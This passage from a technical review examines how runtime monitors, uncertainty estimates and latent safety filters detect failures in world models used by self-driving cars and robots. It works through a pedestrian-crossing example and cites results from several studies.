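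Here $\text{enc}$ turns an image $x$ into a latent state, $f$ changes the image, and $g$ makes the matching change to the state. For example, if $f$ moves a pedestrian one metre to the left, $g$ should change the pedestrian's position by one metre and leave the car's speed unchanged.

A simpler option is to keep an ordinary world model and train a probe, a small extra network that reads physical quantities from the model's latent state. Waldner and colleagues did this for the cube's position. Their planner discarded any push that, according to the probe, would break the rules. The robot obeyed the rules in 64.7% of 400 runs, compared with about 11% without this check. Adding a 4 cm margin for errors in the predicted position raised compliance to 88.7%, and the robot also completed more tasks.

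This is good evidence that an external rule can improve behaviour even when the world model is imperfect. But a probe can fail in unfamiliar scenes, and Bao's work with untrained networks showed that researchers can sometimes read a quantity from a model's state even though the model never learned to use that quantity. A state with built-in physical meaning reduces this risk, but it contains only the quantities its designers chose. If they leave out road friction, the system can't check a rule about icy roads.

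### Possible but false

None of these checks would catch the earlier rollout in which the model wrongly predicts that the pedestrian at the crossing will step back onto the kerb. Even if a probe recovered the predicted positions exactly, the rollout would satisfy the distance rule and every condition in Or's gate. Passing the gate does not imply that a prediction is correct, as Or acknowledges. Waldner and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which the model predicts that a push will leave the cube in a legal square but the real push sends it into the forbidden one.

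Conformal prediction helps a little here because its calibration compares predictions with real outcomes. If the model often wrongly predicted that pedestrians would step back, the recorded errors would be large and so would the bound. But if this happened in only 2% of calibration drives, a bound with a 5% failure rate could leave those errors out.

Another approach is to plan for a range of behaviour instead of relying on a single prediction. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) describes a controller that estimates how hard the car in front might brake and limits its own car's acceleration accordingly. The basic bound averaged 1.56 metres per second squared and a stricter one averaged 2.10, so the stricter version allowed 0.54 less acceleration in the same situation. According to the paper, the guarantee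 doesn't directly cover changed conditions, or braking that depends on what happened a moment before.

At the crossing, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s can cover 2.7 metres in the 1.8 seconds before the car arrives. A monitor could reject any plan that could hit someone able to reach the lane in that time, whatever the rollout shows. This rule would catch the false retreat, but a car that applied it to everyone on the pavement would barely move through a town. To relax the rule safely, engineers need to know how often people near a kerb step into the road.

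## Detecting violations from the model's own uncertainty

The model's own uncertainty can sometimes expose the false retreat at the crossing, which a rule check can't detect because the retreat breaks no rule. If the training data contain little about a situation, several networks trained on them will often predict different outcomes, and a single generative model may produce a different future each time it runs. A monitor can measure this variation and treat it as a warning.

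### Signals before and after an action

| Signal | How a monitor computes it | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Compares predictions from several separately trained networks | Before the action |
| Variation between samples | Runs one generative model several times from the same state and action | Before the action |
| Learned confidence | Uses a network trained to predict how accurate each prediction will be | Before the action |
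| Surprise | Compares the prediction with the next real observation | After the action |

Disagreement is different from ordinary randomness. Suppose five networks all give a pedestrian a 50% chance of stepping back. The outcome is uncertain, but the networks agree about it, and more data might not change their answer. If three networks are sure that the pedestrian will step back and two are sure of the opposite, the data haven't settled the question. Researchers call randomness in the world aleatoric uncertainty and a lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. For $K$ networks with predicted distributions $p_k$, one measure of the second kind is

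$$u = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. When all five networks predict 50%, both terms equal 1 bit and $u$ is zero. With the three-to-two split, the second term is zero and $u$ is 0.97 bits.

Surprise needs only one model, but the monitor has to wait for the outcome:

$$S_{t+1} = -\log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

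An event that the model assigned a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69, and one assigned 1% has a surprise of 4.6. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a system for monitoring AI behaviour, warns against treating surprise as a measure of risk. A plastic bag blowing across the road may be very surprising but harmless, while a crash that the model assigned a high probability has low surprise.

An alarm after the action can still be useful if there is time to respond. The car in the earlier example is 25 metres from the crossing and needs about 12 metres to stop. If the pedestrian keeps walking instead of stepping back, an alarm within about 0.9 seconds leaves enough room to brake. But if a robot lets go of a cup because its model wrongly predicted that the cup would land on the table, the alarm comes when the cup is already falling.

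### Three kinds of failure in generated rollouts

The largest test of signals computed before the outcome comes from Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a 350-million-parameter model, similar to Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated tasks ranging from robot manipulation to Atari games. They found three kinds of failure:

- **Perceptual:** the model misrepresents the scene before it predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may reconstruct the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
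- **Action-ignoring:** the predicted future barely depends on the action. Hansen and Wang detect this by shuffling the actions among examples and checking whether the prediction error rises.
- **Scene-diverging:** the rollout drifts into impossible events, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang then tested three signals that need no labels or extra training. Round-trip error is how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. Generation instability is how much the prediction changes during the final denoising steps. The third signal is the variation between samples. Busy scenes raise all three, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the usual amount of motion in the task.

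On 9,000 held-out sequences, higher values of each signal went with worse rollouts, with a correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude. The table shows AUROCs for two of the failures, along with two simpler measures.

| Signal | Action-ignoring | Scene-diverging |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip error | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Generation instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variation between samples | 0.873 | 0.934 |
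| Motion in the scene alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |

The signals clearly help to find models that ignore actions, but for detecting diverging scenes, the amount of motion alone works about as well. A rollout counts as diverged if it matches the recording no better than a still picture of the last frame, which is hard to beat when little moves. Dividing the signals by motion raises them for these same low-motion tasks, which may explain part of their success. The AUROCs also seem to compare whole tasks, since one baseline, the number of training frames in a task, is the same for every sequence in that task. A runtime monitor has to find the bad moments within a task, which may be harder.

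Hansen and Wang argue that all three failures come mainly from gaps in the data. To test a remedy, they used the round-trip error to choose what to record on ten tasks the model had never seen. The system rolled out candidate action sequences and executed the one with the highest predicted error. They collected 50 recordings per task this way, trained the model further and used it for planning. The table compares the results with those from other ways of collecting 50 recordings.

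| Recordings added | Planning score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| No movement | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions with high predicted error | 0.325 |
| Trained expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |

The targeted recordings were nearly as useful as expert ones, although each score comes from only three episodes per task. Random actions made the generated video much more accurate but lowered the planning score, perhaps because random movement rarely reaches a goal and so gives the model few examples of success.

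The method works well in a simulator, but on a real road it would send the car into the situations its model predicts least well, some of which would be dangerous. Hansen and Wang also leave open whether the results hold for larger models or for real robots with noisy sensors.

### Confidence for each part of a video

One score for a whole rollout doesn't show which part of it is unreliable. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, trained a small network to give a confidence $q$ for each patch of a compressed video. A patch counts as accurate, $y = 1$, if its error is below a chosen tolerance, and otherwise $y = 0$. Training minimises

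$$(q-y)^2$$

averaged over patches. If 80% of patches of a certain kind are accurate, the average loss for that kind is lowest at $q = 0.8$. The loss therefore rewards honest probabilities, not confident ones.

On held-out recordings of a robot arm, the model's confidence was close to the share of patches that were accurate. In one video, a green object appeared from nowhere in the robot's gripper and changed shape, and the confidence map marked it as unreliable. Such a map could help a monitor catch impossible predictions that no written rule covers.

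But a network that gave every patch the average accuracy would also be well calibrated, and it would be useless as a monitor. Confidence correlated fairly weakly with error, at −0.373 for the version with a fixed tolerance and −0.172 for a version that accepts any tolerance. Most patches had small errors, so a monitor that averaged confidence over the frame could also miss a small hazard. If confidence is 0.2 on a pedestrian who fills 1% of the picture and 0.99 everywhere else, the average is still 0.98.

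Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 real robot runs with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or grippers. In the examples they show, the model's confidence is low where the video goes wrong. However, the theoretical guarantee of calibration covers only conditions like those in training. Designers also still have to decide how much doubt on the map of likely errors should stop the robot, which affects how often it stops unnecessarily.

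### False alarms after deployment

Engineers can set that threshold for surprise from successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) compares two detectors based on the same world model. One measures the prediction error once the outcome is known, and the other measures the spread of 16 sampled predictions. Each detector's alarm threshold is its highest score in 19 successful runs. By conformal prediction, a new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding that threshold. The study tested only 20 further successful runs per task, so even zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

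False alarms can become more common when conditions change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) measured them in monitors of robot policies, which don't use a world model but also need a threshold. Across its simulated test suites, the adaptive monitor raised a false alarm in 8.2% to 8.9% of successful episodes, compared with 8.2% to 23.2% for a fixed threshold from an earlier method. When several conditions changed together, the adaptive monitor's rate rose to between 19% and 37%. With this monitor, a robot that completes 200 tasks a day would stop needlessly about 17 times under normal conditions and up to 74 times when several conditions change.

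Adapting the threshold can make the monitor miss failures, so it learns only from successful episodes. When it learned from every episode, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but it caught only 29% of failures instead of 94%, presumably because failures had become part of its baseline for normal behavior.

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) uses surprise to decide which sensor readings to trust. When a reading is very unlike the model's prediction, the system rejects it and relies on another sensor or on the prediction. This kept agents stable in CARLA and Safety Gymnasium when cameras or other sensors failed. However, rejecting a surprising reading could be disastrous if the reading is correct. If the model didn't predict a child running into the road, discarding the camera image would leave the car acting on a rollout in which the road is empty.

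### Latent safety filters

An alarm alone doesn't give the agent a safe action. A latent safety filter also learns a fallback policy and overrides the agent before a failure becomes unavoidable. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such filters for hazards that are hard to describe with geometry, such as spills or toppling blocks. The method has four steps:

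1. People label recorded moments as failures or safe.
2. A classifier learns a margin $\ell(z)$ from the world model's latent state $z$. It is negative for a failure and positive otherwise.
3. The filter learns a value $V(z)$, the worst margin that will occur from $z$ onwards if the agent acts as safely as it can:

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(f(z,a))\right\}$$

Here $f(z,a)$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$.

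4. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state. If the value of that state is at or below a small threshold $\delta$, the filter replaces the action with the safest one it has learned.

A simplified version of the crossing has three states. In the far state, the car is 25 metres from the pedestrian. Braking keeps the car safely in that state, while constant speed takes it to the close state, 7 metres from the pedestrian. From there the car can't stop in time, so both actions lead to the third state, a collision, which is permanent.

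| State | Margin $\ell$ | Value $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 1 | 1 |
| Close | 0.4 | −1 |
| Collision | −1 | −1 |

To find the values, start with $V = \ell$ and apply the equation repeatedly. For the close state, it gives $\min\{0.4, -1\} = -1$. For the far state, it gives $\min\{1, \max(1, -1)\} = 1$, because braking is available. With $\delta = 0.1$, the filter rejects constant speed in the far state and brakes. A check of $\ell$ alone would allow it, since nothing has gone wrong yet in the close state. (A value of 0 for the far state would also satisfy the equation. The filters therefore use a discounted version, which has only one solution.)

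Real latent states have far too many dimensions to store $V$ in a table, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate $V$ and the fallback policy with reinforcement learning inside the world model. In one of their experiments, the state had 544 numbers. The method works with more than one type of world model, and designers can train the failure classifier together with the model or add it afterwards. Because $V$ is only approximate, the filter can't guarantee safety.

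The filter also depends on the model to predict the failure. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the pedestrian vanishes when the car gets close, so driving on leads to a state with a value of 1. The close state's value becomes $\min\{0.4, 1\} = 0.4$, which is above the threshold, so the filter lets the car keep its speed.

### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

The same kind of error occurred in a simulated car used by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. When a rollout took the car into a forbidden area missing from the training data, the model moved it instantly to a safe place. Their remedy is to count a state as a failure if the model is too uncertain about how the agent would get there:

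$$\tilde{\ell}(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

Here $u$ measures an ensemble's disagreement about the last transition, using a version of the entropy formula above that is quick to compute. The constant $\epsilon$ is the maximum disagreement the filter accepts, and $\kappa$ sets the scale.

Suppose $\kappa = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$ in the crossing example, and the ensemble disagrees strongly about what follows the close state, with $u = 0.8$ for both actions. The next predicted state then has a margin of $-0.3$, even though the model predicts an empty road. The close state's value also becomes $-0.3$, so the filter brakes while the car is still far away.

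Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction on familiar recordings. In the block task below, the filter should flag no more than 5% of the steps in at least 95% of familiar runs. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar hazards the filter catches.

The first test used a car that never entered the forbidden area in its 1,000 training recordings. The filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. A detector that checked only whether the predicted state was familiar recognised 56% of the unsafe states. The model tends to predict a familiar-looking state even when the situation is unfamiliar, as it did with the maze walls, so a detector also has to consider the previous state and the action.

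Next, a simulated robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Completed safely | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Unfamiliar states only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
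| Known failures and ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| Known failures and simple variance of predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

The filter that considers only known failures, the kind Nakamura and colleagues designed, cut the failure rate from 41% to 30%. Adding disagreement prevented another 10 failures per 100 runs. But the filter then replaced actions about five times as often, and safe completions rose by only four points because more runs timed out. Seo and colleagues describe this behaviour as not conservative, which is hard to reconcile with replacing more than a third of the robot's actions. Some of those replacements were necessary, but the table doesn't show how many. Simple variance, which mixes disagreement with ordinary randomness, gave slightly fewer failures but had much greater drawbacks.

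They also tested the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga. The training data contained 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. When the team replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, the filter led to fewer failures than the one that ignored uncertainty. An extra rule stops the robot and requests human help if even the fallback action is too uncertain. In one demonstration, the robot continued when the target block had a new colour but stopped when the image was very different from the training data. Stopping is a reasonable fallback in Jenga, but it would not be for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

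### When every network misses the same hazard

These methods assume that a model will be uncertain where it is wrong, but networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If the recordings contain 10,000 pedestrians who noticed an approaching car and stepped back, and none who kept walking while looking at a phone, every network will predict that the next pedestrian steps back. In the crossing example, $u$ might then be 0.1, so that $\kappa(\epsilon-u) = 0.4$. The close state keeps its value of 0.4, and the filter lets the car drive on.

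A larger ensemble would help little. If 10% of hazards are missing from the data in this way and every network misses them, while each network independently misses 20% of the rest, then about 10.03% of hazards are missed by all the networks in an ensemble of five, and about 10% in an ensemble of 20. Seo and colleagues' networks also receive the same latent state from the same encoder. If the encoder leaves out a child behind a van, the child can't cause the networks' predictions to differ. Wang and colleagues call this common-mode failure and trace it to shared representations and shared data.

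Ensembles can still work despite this objection. In the car test, no network had seen the forbidden area either, yet the filter recognised nearly all the unsafe states because entering that area was new to every network. The danger is greatest when a harmful situation resembles many harmless ones. Targeted data collection has the same weakness. It gathers data where uncertainty is high, so it would not record more pedestrians of a kind the model seems to predict well.

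A surprise monitor can also miss a real fault almost every time. *Detecting Silent Action-Interface Mismatch with Calibrated Relational World Models* (2026) tests whether a monitor detects when a robot's movements no longer match its commands. For one fault, a constant sideways offset, the monitor raised an alarm in only about 3% of cases. Yet its scores identified the right fault 73% of the time when used to choose which of seven possible faults best explained the data. The scores contained evidence of the fault, but those for faulty and normal runs overlapped too much for a threshold to separate them.

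One response is to collect examples of failures. In the block task, the filter that learned from both known failures and disagreement failed in 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the one trained only on successes. Labelling can take little work. According to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the detector in *Foresight* (2026) learns from whether each run succeeded, so nobody has to mark when it went wrong. However, a model trained on many accidents may predict them too often, as the driving model trained on crash footage sometimes did. Failure data also help only with the kinds of failure that somebody has recorded.

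Another option is to use a source of evidence that doesn't share the blind spot, such as a radar that measures the distance to the pedestrian even if the camera's encoder has dropped them. The survey describes Check-VLA, which compares a robot's progress with the predictions of a separately trained world model whose parameters stay fixed. Separate training isn't enough to make two models independent if they learned from the same recordings. Independent monitors help more. If two of them each miss 20% of hazards, only 4% of hazards get past both. But if each also raises a false alarm on 5% of trips and either can stop the car, the car stops needlessly on almost 10% of trips. A radar also can't predict whether the pedestrian will step back, though it can show sooner that they haven't.

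Designers can also lower the threshold $\epsilon$, so that the filter intervenes at smaller disagreements. In Seo and colleagues' car test, lowering it by 0.3 raised the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 96%, but reduced the share of safe states that it accepted from 93% to 85%. Raising it by 0.3 was much worse, since the filter then recognised only 43% of unsafe states. If the designers aren't sure where the threshold belongs, it is therefore sensible to set it low. A lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem of the pedestrian with the phone, though. The networks agree as closely about that person as about the thousands who did step back, so a threshold low enough to stop the car for that pedestrian would also stop it for everyone who steps back.
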